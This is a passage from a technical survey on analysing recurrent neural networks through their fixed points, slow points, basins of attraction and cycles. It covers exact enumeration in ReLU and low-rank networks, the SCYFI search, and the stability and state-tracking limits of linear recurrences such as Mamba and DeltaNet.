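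The 2024 study left the role of the fixed points and their basins to future work. The extended version, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, gives the same counts and still has no perturbation test. It adds a data set of airline requests in which 74% of the examples belong to one category. The network's overall accuracy was 93.7%, but it classified none of the test requests about meals correctly. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain the errors by how well the clusters separate and line up with the readout, without using fixed points.

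### Context and shared motifs

Some tasks require the network to choose which input to add up. *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population* describes an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013) in which monkeys watched moving, coloured dots and chose between two options based on either motion or colour, depending on the context. Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same problem and found a line of approximate fixed points for each context. Both inputs disturb the state, but once the state settles, only the relevant input has moved it along the line. In the formula above, the context changes ℓ so that ℓᵀBx is close to zero for the irrelevant input.

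It is still unclear whether the brain works this way. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found that two mechanisms fit the data equally well, one in which the context changes the recurrent dynamics and another in which it slightly changes the inputs. A reduced model can therefore fit the recorded activity well but have the wrong mechanism.

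Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks that each learn many tasks and found that tasks share parts of the fixed-point structure, called dynamical motifs. For instance, tasks that involve remembering an angle use the same ring of approximate fixed points. In networks whose units could have only positive activity, clusters of units implemented particular motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes a similar set of 15 tasks, in which one group of inputs indicates the current task and others carry noisy sensory signals.

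### Replacing the network

Very few studies have run a reduced model in place of the network. Sussillo and Barak did so for the moving-average network, using linear models around 2,000 slow points and following the model of the nearest slow point at each moment. When a pulse arrives, the network must store the new value and move the previous one into the place of the older value. Sussillo and Barak started the network and its replacement from the same states and compared them after a single pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one. These correspond to typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27, and the second is large for pulses between about −1 and 1. The errors could also accumulate over a sequence of pulses.

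In an LSTM trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, the linear model at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. Over whole reviews, however, the linearized network classified much worse than the original. A model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM despite being linear, so the task was not too hard for a linear model. They attribute the linearized network's failure to small approximation errors that accumulate. The slow mode contributes to this because its eigenvalue of 0.999 preserves both errors and evidence. After 175 words, 84% of an error along that mode remains.

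Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had more success in 2020 with a new model based on their explanation. They began with a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. They then added 400 modifier words whose effects decay over the following words, and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. The bag-of-words model classified 93.57% of Yelp reviews correctly, the GRU 95.84% and the extended model 95.63%, so the additions closed about 90% of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU.

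The extended model's similar accuracy is good evidence that the explanation includes most of what makes the GRU accurate. But the extended model learned its weights from the reviews, not from the GRU, and the two can give different answers. On IMDB reviews, the extended model was right 90.75% of the time and the GRU 89.63%, so they must disagree on some reviews, and a safety property proved for the extended model would not carry over to the GRU.

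### Do networks trained on the same task share their fixed points?

If every network trained on a task had the same fixed points, researchers could analyse one network and apply the result to the others. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks share fixed points on the three-bit memory, the sine generator and context-dependent integration. They trained networks with every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, which penalizes large weights. They used 30 random starts for each of the 96 combinations, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

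For the memory task, they turned each network's fixed points into a graph by slightly disturbing the state at each fixed point 100 times and recording which other fixed point it moved to. These graphs were very similar across architectures, while the geometry of the networks' activity differed much more. The networks were also similar in the sine task, where they typically had one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. They concluded that the arrangement of fixed points often appears universal, even where the activity looks different.

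Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed the same number of fixed points in every network to compare the graphs, so they discarded networks whose number differed from the most common one. These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they are the clearest exceptions to universality. Sussillo and Barak's memory network may be another exception. Three independent copies of the one-unit network would make a three-bit memory with 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 points with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The example network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues show has the same kinds of points. Sussillo and Barak instead found 16 with one unstable direction, none with two or three, and 2 with four. Unlike Maheswaranathan and colleagues, they trained only the output weights, and their search may have missed some points.

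Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much larger differences. They first trained 10,000 two-unit networks to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. Networks that reached the target at time 10 behaved very differently afterwards. Some had learned a stable fixed point near the target, some had learned a limit cycle, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

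They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks. One task was to compare two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse in slow points, and others in limit cycles. The training settings differed only in the number of units. Turner and colleagues call their results only superficially opposite to those of the universality study, and suggest that the difference comes from the choice of tasks and from their use of inputs outside the training range.

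More recent work supports parts of both positions. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks. Larger networks were more alike, and harder tasks made the dynamics more similar but the weights more different. Yamaguti and Nakamura found several internal structures among networks trained on the same rhythms with the same loss, although the relative independence of the units behind the theta rhythm largely persisted across runs.

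*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) supports convergence with a proof. Suppose a system receives noisy observations of a hidden D-dimensional quantity and must judge which side of each of several linear boundaries it lies on. If the boundaries point in at least D independent directions and the system gives the correct probabilities, its state must encode the best estimate of the hidden quantity. The paper's trained recurrent networks kept this estimate in a two-dimensional continuous attractor. The theorem doesn't require the state to stay still, though, so it doesn't imply that two networks have the same fixed points.

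*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that trained networks can solve tasks without relying on fixed points. Its method trains a series of networks on one task and penalizes each new network if the activity of earlier ones linearly predicts its own. On every task tested, the resulting networks stored information in changing patterns of activity, without fixed-point attractors or sheets of slow points. Some of them did better than standard networks on difficult inputs outside the training range. The tasks therefore don't require fixed points, which are common in standard networks partly because standard training favours them. An analysis of one network is a good guide to where to look in another, but a proof about the second network has to be based on its own weights.

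### Unsampled states and larger tasks

All of these analyses start from states that the network visited on ordinary inputs, and its behaviour elsewhere can be very different. Turner and colleagues trained the networks in their delay task on delays of 5 to 24 steps. A network that used limit cycles performed well in this range, but its output began to oscillate with longer delays and larger pulses. In another task, the network had to measure the interval between two pulses and then respond after the same interval. One network, trained on intervals of 20 to 50 steps, learned to count down from 50 at the first pulse, so when the second pulse came too late, it responded without waiting for it.

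Turner and colleagues found these behaviours by running the networks for much longer and with unusual inputs, then merging states that had the same output and the same past and future. In the interval task, most of the 400 networks fell into four main types. This method covers more than a search from training trajectories, but still only a sample. The gap is serious for a world model because a planner may choose actions that lead to states missing from the training data.

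It is also uncertain whether the method works for larger tasks. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and wrote that its use on higher-dimensional problems remained to be seen. The sentiment networks learned from real text, but a bag-of-words model does nearly as well on that task, so the network has little to store beyond one running total.

The number of units is a smaller problem than the number of things the network must store. A memory for 20 independent bits needs about a million attractors, one for each combination. If it consisted of 20 copies of the one-unit network, it would have 3²⁰ fixed points, or about 3.5 billion, and a search from 10,000 starts could find at most 10,000 of them. Yet the whole network could be explained by describing one unit and saying that there are 20 independent copies. A world model that tracks many objects could have the same problem, and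 a list of its fixed points would be useful only if the analyst could first separate the state into parts that barely affect each other.

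## Exact enumeration in piecewise-linear networks

A numerical search never shows that its list of fixed points is complete. For one class of networks, linear algebra can produce the full list. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A common form is

h' = Ah + W max(h, 0) + b

where A is a diagonal matrix of self-weights, W holds the weights between units, and b is a constant that includes any constant input.

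The network is nonlinear only because units switch on and off. Once we know which units are positive, the update is h' = Jh + b, where J is A plus W with the columns of the inactive units set to zero. With M units there are 2^M patterns of signs, so the state space consists of 2^M regions with one linear rule in each. A fixed point in a region must satisfy

(I − J)h = b

which normally has exactly one solution. If the solution lies in the region, it is a fixed point of the network, and J is its exact Jacobian. If it lies outside, the network follows a different rule there and the solution is false (the usual term is "virtual"). Every fixed point lies in some region, so solving all 2^M systems and discarding the false solutions gives all of them.

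### Two units that inhibit each other

Take two units with a self-weight of 0.5, a weight of −1 from each to the other through the ReLU, and a bias of 1:

h₁' = 0.5h₁ − max(h₂, 0) + 1

h₂' = 0.5h₂ − max(h₁, 0) + 1

If only the first unit is positive, it gets no inhibition, so h₁ = 0.5h₁ + 1 and h₁ = 2. The second unit then satisfies h₂ = 0.5h₂ − 2 + 1, so h₂ = −2. Both signs match the assumption. The four regions give:

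| Signs of h₁ and h₂ | Solution | In its region? | Eigenvalues of J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + and − | (2, −2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 | attractor |
| − and + | (−2, 2) | yes | 0.5, 0.5 | attractor |
| + and + | (2/3, 2/3) | yes | −0.5, 1.5 | saddle |
| − and − | (2, 2) | no | 0.5, 0.5 | false solution |

From its eigenvalues alone, the false solution would look like a third attractor. Only the check on its signs rules it out.

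This network is another one-bit memory, which stores which unit is larger. At the next step, the difference d = h₁ − h₂ becomes 0.5d + max(h₁, 0) − max(h₂, 0), which always has the same sign as d. The line h₁ = h₂ therefore separates the two basins, and every state with h₁ > h₂ converges to (2, −2).

The same algebra applies to a range of constant inputs. If the two biases are b₁ and b₂, the solution with only the first unit positive is (2b₁, 2b₂ − 4b₁). It is a true fixed point exactly when b₁ > 0 and b₂ ≤ 2b₁. With b₁ = 1, raising b₂ from 1 to 2 moves this attractor from (2, −2) to (2, 0), where it meets the saddle on the boundary between regions. When b₂ exceeds 2, both fixed points disappear and the network can no longer hold that value. This is a border-collision bifurcation. Numerical searches at a series of input values could only narrow down where it happens.

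If J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, I − J has no inverse, and the region contains either no fixed point or a whole line or plane of them. Such a line or plane lets a ReLU network hold a continuous quantity without drift.

### Jumping to the region of the false solution

Twenty units give about a million regions, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points) that usually visits only a few of them:

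1. Pick a pattern of signs at random.
2. Solve the linear system for that region.
3. If the solution has the assumed signs, record it.
4. If not, move to the region where the false solution lies and return to step 2.

SCYFI limits the number of jumps from each random start and stops after a set number of consecutive starts find nothing new.

In the two-unit example, a start with both units negative gives the false solution (2, 2). SCYFI then jumps to the region where both are positive, solves again and finds the saddle. Starts in the other three regions succeed immediately. No jump leads to either attractor, so SCYFI finds each one only if a random start falls in its region. After ten starts, the chance that at least one attractor is missing is still about 11%.

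A search can also get stuck. For h' = 0.5h + max(h, 0) + 1, assuming h is positive gives a candidate fixed point of −2, and assuming h is negative gives 2, so the search alternates between the two until it reaches its limit. This network has no fixed point, but in larger networks a search can get stuck in the same way even when fixed points exist elsewhere.

SCYFI also looks for cycles. A k-cycle is a set of k states that the network visits in turn, and each is a fixed point of the update applied k times. SCYFI picks a sequence of k regions, combines their linear rules, solves for the cycle and checks that every state lies in the region chosen for it.

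Cycles matter because a list of fixed points can omit every attractor. The only fixed point of the one-unit network h' = 0.5h − 4 max(h, 0) + 1 is 2/9, which is unstable because the slope there is −3.5. But the network also has a stable 3-cycle through the states 14/15, −34/15 and −2/15. Each pass around the cycle shrinks a small disturbance to 87.5% of its size. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (Monfared and Durstewitz, 2019) gives the exact condition for such cycles. If the slope is a for negative states and d for positive ones, and the constant term is positive, a 3-cycle with one positive state exists when a > 0 and d < −(1 + a)/a. For a = 0.5, this means d < −3. The paper extends the result to cycles of any length and to many dimensions, but only for weight matrices of a special form near a single boundary.

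### How far SCYFI's results go

Eisenmann and colleagues ran two tests of how SCYFI's search grows with cycle length and network size. In networks with two units, the median number of region sequences it tried before finding a first k-cycle rose about linearly with k, while the number for an exhaustive search rises exponentially. For larger networks, they constructed weights around one known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI visited before finding it. With weights of a size typical of trained networks, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units. Both tests ended when SCYFI found a single cycle or fixed point, so they do not measure the computation needed to find all of them.

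Their proofs of speed cover two special families of weights. In the first, the weights are small enough that every step brings any two states closer together, so there is exactly one fixed point anyway. In the second, all the true and false solutions lie in a small number of regions.

They also applied SCYFI to a network trained on the membrane potential of a rodent cortical neuron. The network has six state variables and 20 ReLUs, which give 2²⁰ (1,048,576) on-off patterns. SCYFI found a stable 39-cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. They then ran it at successive points in training to explain a sudden jump in the loss, where the model lost the behaviour it had learned and its states diverged towards minus infinity. An eigenvalue had reached 1, and the corresponding solution had moved off to infinity, as the fixed point 1/(1 − a) of h' = ah + 1 does when a approaches 1. An exact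 list of solutions therefore holds only for the weights it was computed from.

Eisenmann and colleagues argue that SCYFI almost surely converges, because with enough random starts it will have started in every region. With M ReLUs, the chance that r starts all miss a given region is (1 − 2^−M)^r. For 20 ReLUs, this chance falls below 1% after about 4.8 million starts. Covering all the regions with the same confidence takes about 19 million, although they present 4.8 million as enough. Solving each region's system once takes only 1.05 million solutions and is certain to cover every region. The convergence argument is correct, but it gives no practical way to certify that a list is complete.

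### A complete list for low-rank networks

Many on-off patterns may be impossible, and a complete search can skip those. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* uses this to find every fixed point of a network whose recurrent weight matrix has low rank. Its networks have N units and run in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + UVᵀφ(x)

U and V are N × R matrices, so the weight matrix UVᵀ has rank at most R. The function φ is a ReLU with a separate threshold θᵢ for each unit.

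At a fixed point, x = UVᵀφ(x), so x = Uz for some vector z with R entries. If uᵢ is row i of U, unit i switches on where uᵢ · z = θᵢ. This equation describes a hyperplane in R-dimensional space (a line if R = 2 and a plane if R = 3). The number of possible patterns is therefore the number of regions into which N hyperplanes can cut that space.

To count them, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through into two. The number of regions it passes through equals the number of pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it, and the new hyperplane is itself a space of R − 1 dimensions. If ρ(N, R) is the largest possible number of regions, then

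ρ(N, R) = ρ(N − 1, R) + ρ(N − 1, R − 1)

This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, and it gives

ρ(N, R) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the N hyperplanes. Three lines, for instance, cut a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight patterns of three units. For a fixed rank R, the total grows in proportion to N^R instead of 2^N.

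The proof also shows how to find the regions. The method computes each point where R hyperplanes meet, records the 2^R patterns around it, and then solves one system of R equations for each distinct pattern. Parallel hyperplanes, or more than R meeting at a point, need extra steps but do not change how the amount of computation grows. A rank-2 network with 128 units has at most 8,257 regions, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns in general. The method finds every fixed point, and the amount of computation is known in advance and doesn't depend on the network's dynamics.

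SCYFI, an approximate search, generally missed some of the 17 fixed points in this paper's main comparison. It also failed to find all 17 in a rank-2 network with 128 units, possibly because its random starts kept leading to the same regions. Starting only from patterns that can occur improved the results. SCYFI can still be faster than the complete method for networks with small enough weights.

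The method becomes impractical as the rank rises. A rank-3 network with 512 units, the size the paper used for recordings of brain waves, has at most 22 million regions with ordinary ReLUs, or 178 million with the paper's units, which have two kinks each. At rank 12, the bound for 512 ordinary ReLUs is about 6 × 10²³. Recordings from a monkey that made reaching movements under 108 conditions required a rank of 36 in the paper.

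The same count applies to the cortical-neuron network. Its 20 ReLUs act on a six-dimensional state, so at most 60,460 of the 1,048,576 patterns can occur. A laptop could quickly list all of the network's fixed points, but not all of its 39-cycles, because 60,460 patterns can form about 10¹⁸⁶ sequences of length 39.

### Tracing basin boundaries

A list of attractors does not show which starting states lead to each one. The boundary between two basins is often the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of all states that converge to it. In the two-unit example, this is the line h₁ = h₂. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, describe an algorithm that traces these sets from one region to the next:

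1. Find a saddle with SCYFI. Within its region, the stable manifold is a flat piece through the saddle, spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle.
2. Sample points on this piece and run the network backward from them, so that some land in neighbouring regions.
3. In each new region, fit a flat or curved surface to the points that landed there.
4. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions appear or the algorithm reaches a limit.

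The unstable manifold is the set of states that lead back to the saddle when time runs backward. Running the network forward from points near the saddle, along the eigenvectors with eigenvalues outside the unit circle, traces out this manifold.

The first piece is exact, but the later ones depend on sampling, so the algorithm misses any part of the boundary in a region that no sampled point reaches. The curved surfaces are also approximations. Each step of the network is linear within a region and maps flat pieces to flat pieces, so a part of the boundary that looks curved consists of many small flat pieces. Any saddle that SCYFI misses leaves a gap in the boundary.

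Running the network backward also requires each state to have exactly one predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues test for this with the determinants of J, which must have the same sign in neighbouring regions. The two-unit example fails the test because the determinant is −0.75 where both units are positive and 0.25 elsewhere. The state (0.5, 0.5) has two predecessors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and (2, 2) has none. The algorithm first tries the linear rule of its current region when choosing a predecessor, so from the saddle it would keep finding predecessors with both units positive and never reach the other half of the boundary, where both are negative.

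Eisenmann and colleagues point out that solutions of differential equations can normally be traced backward uniquely, so a network that reproduces such an equation should be invertible. They penalize negative determinants during training, and in their tests, applying the penalty to 1% of the regions was enough to make almost the whole network invertible. But there is no reason to expect invertibility in a network trained to forget irrelevant inputs, because forgetting means that different states lead to the same one. Invertibility always fails in the common design h' = max(Wh + b, 0), because J has a determinant of zero in any region with an inactive unit.

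The traced boundaries were tested by running the network from random states and from states on the boundary. The score is roughly the share of random states whose trajectories stay farther from the saddle, as a fraction of their starting distance, than any trajectory from the boundary. It was about 0.97 for a model of a two-variable oscillator, 0.95 for a 15-variable decision network and 0.76 for a 25-variable model of a cortical neuron.

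This neuron model has two attractors, a resting state and a 38-cycle that corresponds to spiking. The resting state is about 1.2 from the basin boundary and the lowest point of the cycle is about 2.3 from it, so a smaller disturbance can push the model out of rest than out of spiking at that point. These distances could serve as safety margins, but the true margin is smaller than the calculated one if the algorithm has missed a nearer piece of the boundary. A proved region of attraction can only underestimate the margin, because it always lies inside the basin. In the two-unit example, the boundary is known exactly, and a network at an attractor stays in that attractor's basin after any disturbance shorter than 2√2 (about 2.83).

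The manifolds can also reveal chaos, in which tiny differences between states grow until the trajectories are unrelated. If the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross at another point, the trajectory through that point leaves the saddle and later returns to it. A theorem by Smale and Birkhoff shows that such a crossing implies chaos if the manifolds are not tangent there. Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-variable map, and the crossings matched an analytical calculation. In a network trained on human electrocardiograms, they found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles and concluded that it confirmed chaos. However, a crossing between two saddles implies chaos only if trajectories also lead back from the second saddle to the first. In a chaotic network the manifolds can fold infinitely often, and then the algorithm can no longer describe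 them piece by piece.

### Continuous time

In continuous time, these networks follow dh/dt = Ah + W max(h, 0) + b. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) again finds the fixed points by solving one linear system per region, now Jh = −b, and applying the same check on the signs. SCYFI needs only this change of equation.

Within a region, each variable is a sum of exponentials in time plus a constant, so a trajectory has an exact formula until it reaches the next boundary. For a limit cycle that passes through r regions, the unknowns are the r times it spends in them and the M − 1 coordinates of the point where it enters the first region. The trajectory must reach a boundary at the end of each of these times and return to where it began, which gives the same number of equations. These equations are exact but have no general closed-form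 solution, so Brändle and colleagues solve them numerically, starting from a guess at the sequence of regions and the times. The solver took under 15 seconds for networks with fewer than 40 variables and 30 ReLUs, but it finds one cycle from each guess and cannot show that there are no others.

One such network, trained on recordings from a cortical neuron, has a stable fixed point and a limit cycle that corresponds to spiking. Only six of its 25 variables pass through a ReLU, so it has 64 regions, and solving 64 linear systems, one in each region, would give every fixed point. Designers can therefore make a complete list of fixed points easier to compute by limiting the number of ReLUs.

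### What an exact list leaves out

Exact enumeration needs no cutoff for deciding when a state counts as fixed, but it leaves out slow points. Take the network that trapped SCYFI and replace its constant 1 with a:

h' = 0.5h + max(h, 0) + a

When a = −0.0001, there are two fixed points, at −0.0002 and +0.0002. When a = +0.0001, both solutions are false, so the exact list is empty, but a ghost remains at zero and the network takes 34 steps to get from −1 past +1. A false solution just across a boundary is a sign of such a ghost, so an analyst should keep these solutions.

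The method is also exact only in exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding errors can change the sign of a coordinate very close to zero, which can make the method reject a true solution or accept a false one. Interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds, can settle most of these cases.

The largest gap is that exact enumeration requires a piecewise-linear network, and a tanh unit is not exactly linear in any region. One could replace tanh with a piecewise-linear approximation and list all the fixed points of the new network, but the list would apply to the original only with a proved bound on the difference between the two. Gated networks, including the gated recurrent unit in DreamerV3, have a further problem because their gates multiply one function of the state by another. Even with piecewise-linear gates, the update would be quadratic within each region, and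 a quadratic system can have many solutions where a linear one has one.

A world model built from ReLUs would avoid both problems, and if it had few enough of them, enumeration could find every fixed point for a given constant input and action. The networks in these tests each reproduce a single system, such as a neuron or an oscillator, so the tests do not show whether a network with so few ReLUs could predict an environment well enough for an agent to plan in it.

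## Exact analysis of linear recurrences

A ReLU network follows a different linear rule in each region of its state space. A linear recurrence follows a single rule everywhere:

h' = Ah + Bx

Several families of sequence models use this update and put their nonlinear functions between layers instead of inside the recurrence. S4, the structured state-space sequence model, starts from a continuous-time system dh/dt = Ãh + B̃x and converts it to steps of length Δ, which gives A = exp(ΔÃ). Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, arrived at a similar design from ordinary recurrent networks. Removing the tanh from the recurrence raised accuracy on ListOps, a long-sequence task, from 43.9% to 50.4%. After a few more changes, the resulting Linear Recurrent Unit did about as well as S4 on a benchmark of six such tasks. In Mamba, a language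 model, A also changes with the input at every step.

These models are popular partly because they train quickly. Two linear steps in a row make another linear step, so a computer can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and process T steps in about log₂ T rounds. The same property makes exact analysis possible.

### One fixed point and a bound on the state

Under a constant input x, a linear recurrence has the fixed point

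h* = (I − A)⁻¹Bx

and no other, provided that A has no eigenvalue equal to 1. After t steps, the distance from it is h_t − h* = Aᵗ(h₀ − h*). This is the same formula as for the linear model near a fixed point of a nonlinear network, but here it is exact at any distance. (Linear models that researchers fit to a nonlinear network share the algebra but not the exactness.) The Jacobian is A at every state, so the input moves the fixed point without affecting its stability. If all the eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, the basin of attraction is the whole state space.

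Almost every matrix becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates, if we allow complex numbers. The recurrence then splits into independent units of the form h' = λh + b, where b is the contribution of the input. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, list everything such a unit can do while b stays constant:

| Eigenvalue λ | Behaviour of the state | A small disturbance |
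|---|---|---|
| inside the unit circle | converges to b/(1 − λ) | fades |
| on the circle, but not 1 | circles b/(1 − λ) at a constant distance | keeps its size |
| exactly 1 | stays put if b = 0, otherwise moves by b at every step | stays the same |
| outside the circle | diverges, unless it starts exactly at b/(1 − λ) | grows |

The linear recurrence h' = 0.9h + x, with x held at 1, has a fixed point at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A unit that starts at 0 moves towards it through 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The time constant is 1/|ln 0.9|, or about 9.5 steps, and less than 1% of an input remains after 44 steps.

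We can also bound the state when the input varies. If |x| never exceeds 1 and the state starts between −10 and 10, the next state is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 in size, so the state never leaves that interval. In general, the bound is the largest |b| divided by 1 − |λ|, and it applies to every possible input sequence. By the same calculation, if noise of at most 0.05 disturbs the unit at each step, the state stays within 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 of where it would otherwise have been.

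The bound gets looser as the memory gets longer. Orvieto and colleagues show that if the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the state approaches 1/(1 − |λ|²). For λ = 0.999, the state's typical size is then about 22. The bound for inputs between −1 and 1 is 1,000, and anyone proving safety has to use that bound unless they can rule out long runs of inputs in the same direction.

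Designers can guarantee that a linear recurrence is stable before training it. In the Linear Recurrent Unit, each eigenvalue is exp(−exp(ν) + iθ), where ν and θ are learned. Its magnitude, exp(−exp(ν)), is below 1 for every ν, although in single precision it rounds to exactly 1 once exp(ν) falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The guarantee also raised accuracy on Pathfinder, a task with long-range dependencies, from 65.4% to 93.5%.

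### Memory without error correction

A stable linear recurrence cannot hold two different values without input. If two copies of the unit with recurrent weight 0.9 start at +1 and −1 and receive the same inputs, they are less than 0.02 apart after 44 steps. The tanh unit h' = tanh(2h) keeps these two starting states apart indefinitely because it has two attractors.

With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the linear unit becomes h' = h + x. Every state is a fixed point when x = 0, so the unit can store any number, but any error in the stored value also persists. Noise of at most 0.05 per step can move a stored +1 to zero in 20 steps, whereas the tanh unit corrects errors of this size.

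*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that a linear recurrence that preserves its stored states exactly cannot correct errors along the directions between them. Consider a sequence of inputs that should leave the stored value unchanged, such as two flips of a switch. Over this sequence the updates combine into a single map, h → Ah + b. If the map returns two stored states c₁ and c₂ to themselves, subtracting one equation from the other gives A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂. The map therefore leaves any error along the line from c₁ to c₂ unchanged, and later errors add to it. If the two states are 2 apart and each pass adds an error of 0.001 toward the wrong state, the stored state is halfway there after 1,000 passes.

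Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. In one task, parity, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far in the input is odd or even. In another, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of permutations. The table gives the longest tested sequence on which one-layer and two-layer networks reached at least 90% accuracy. Each entry is the best result from many training settings and three random seeds.

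| Network | Parity (one layer, two layers) | Three objects (one layer, two layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | failed, 60 | failed, failed |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000, 1,000 | 100, 200 |
| Linear network with input-dependent gates | 1,000, 700 | 500, 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The linear networks' success on parity is weak evidence of reliable memory, because an error on that task can change sign at every flip without growing large enough to matter. To test directly whether the networks correct errors, Chung and colleagues added noise to the hidden state. The tanh network shrank the disturbance by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Mamba also shrank it, but only because its whole state decays. The linear network with input-dependent gates amplified the disturbance even though it reached 1,000 steps on the three-object task, so high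 accuracy on long sequences is not evidence that a network is stable.

Mamba can partly remedy this by keeping an eigenvalue near 1 while there is nothing new to store and setting it near 0 when a new value arrives, which erases the old value along with its error. This works for storing the most recent value but not for parity, where the new value depends on the old one.

### Gates that depend on the input

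When gates make A depend on the input, the update is h' = A(x)h + b(x). It is still linear in h for any given x, and the exact formulas still apply to any known input sequence. However, the eigenvalues of the separate matrices no longer determine stability. Suppose one input gives a matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another gives one with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so a network that receives either input constantly is stable. If the inputs alternate, the largest eigenvalue of the product is about 4.49, and the state grows by that factor every two steps. (Switching between actions can destabilize a nonlinear network in the same way.)

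Diagonal matrices cannot combine like this, because each coordinate is multiplied only by its own entries. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, but its entries can be arbitrarily close to 1, which makes the bound above useless. The way it scales its input gives a better one. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues describe, the update of each coordinate is equivalent to

h' = ah + (1 − a)Bx/|Λ|

where a is the gate, between 0 and 1, and Λ is a negative constant. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and Bx/|Λ|. It can therefore never exceed the larger of the starting state and the largest value of |Bx|/|Λ|, whatever the gates do. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give Mamba a simpler input term, ΔBx. With that term the bound also depends on the largest step length Δ that the network can choose.

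Other designs mix coordinates. DeltaNet uses A = I − βkkᵀ, where the input determines the number β and the unit vector k. Grazzi and colleagues point out that such matrices never lengthen a vector, so their products cannot grow. The inputs can still make the state grow without bound. For example, the updates h' = −h and h' = 2 − h each keep the state bounded when repeated, but applying the first and then the second adds 2 to h, so alternating them sends the state to infinity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rotations about two different centres.

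For matrices without a helpful structure, we can look for a single measure of energy that decreases for every possible gate value when there is no driving input. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) proved that, under explicit conditions, such a measure guarantees a bounded state for all bounded inputs and all gate sequences. They also derived a related energy condition for Mamba's recurrence and penalized violations of it during training. Across 28 forecasting tests, violations at the sampled points fell by about 92%, and the forecasting error changed by less than 0.018%. The penalty did not make forecasts more accurate when the inputs were disturbed. They also state that meeting the condition at sampled points does not certify the whole network, which has other layers around the recurrence.

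### What linear recurrences cannot compute

The restrictions that make these models easy to bound also limit what they can compute. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision cannot compute parity for sequences of arbitrary length if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. On a long run of ones, the correct answer alternates between odd and even at every step. But the network applies the same matrix each time, so its state converges or diverges without alternating, and at finite precision it eventually stops changing.

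A linear recurrence can compute parity if it has an eigenvalue of −1. For example, if h starts at 0, each input of 1 changes it to 1 − h, and each input of 0 leaves it unchanged, then h switches between 0 and 1 with every 1 in the input. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], and both models' parity scores rose from almost 0 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, such as those of a 120-degree rotation, because repeatedly applying a matrix with only real eigenvalues leaves the state alternating between at most two values.

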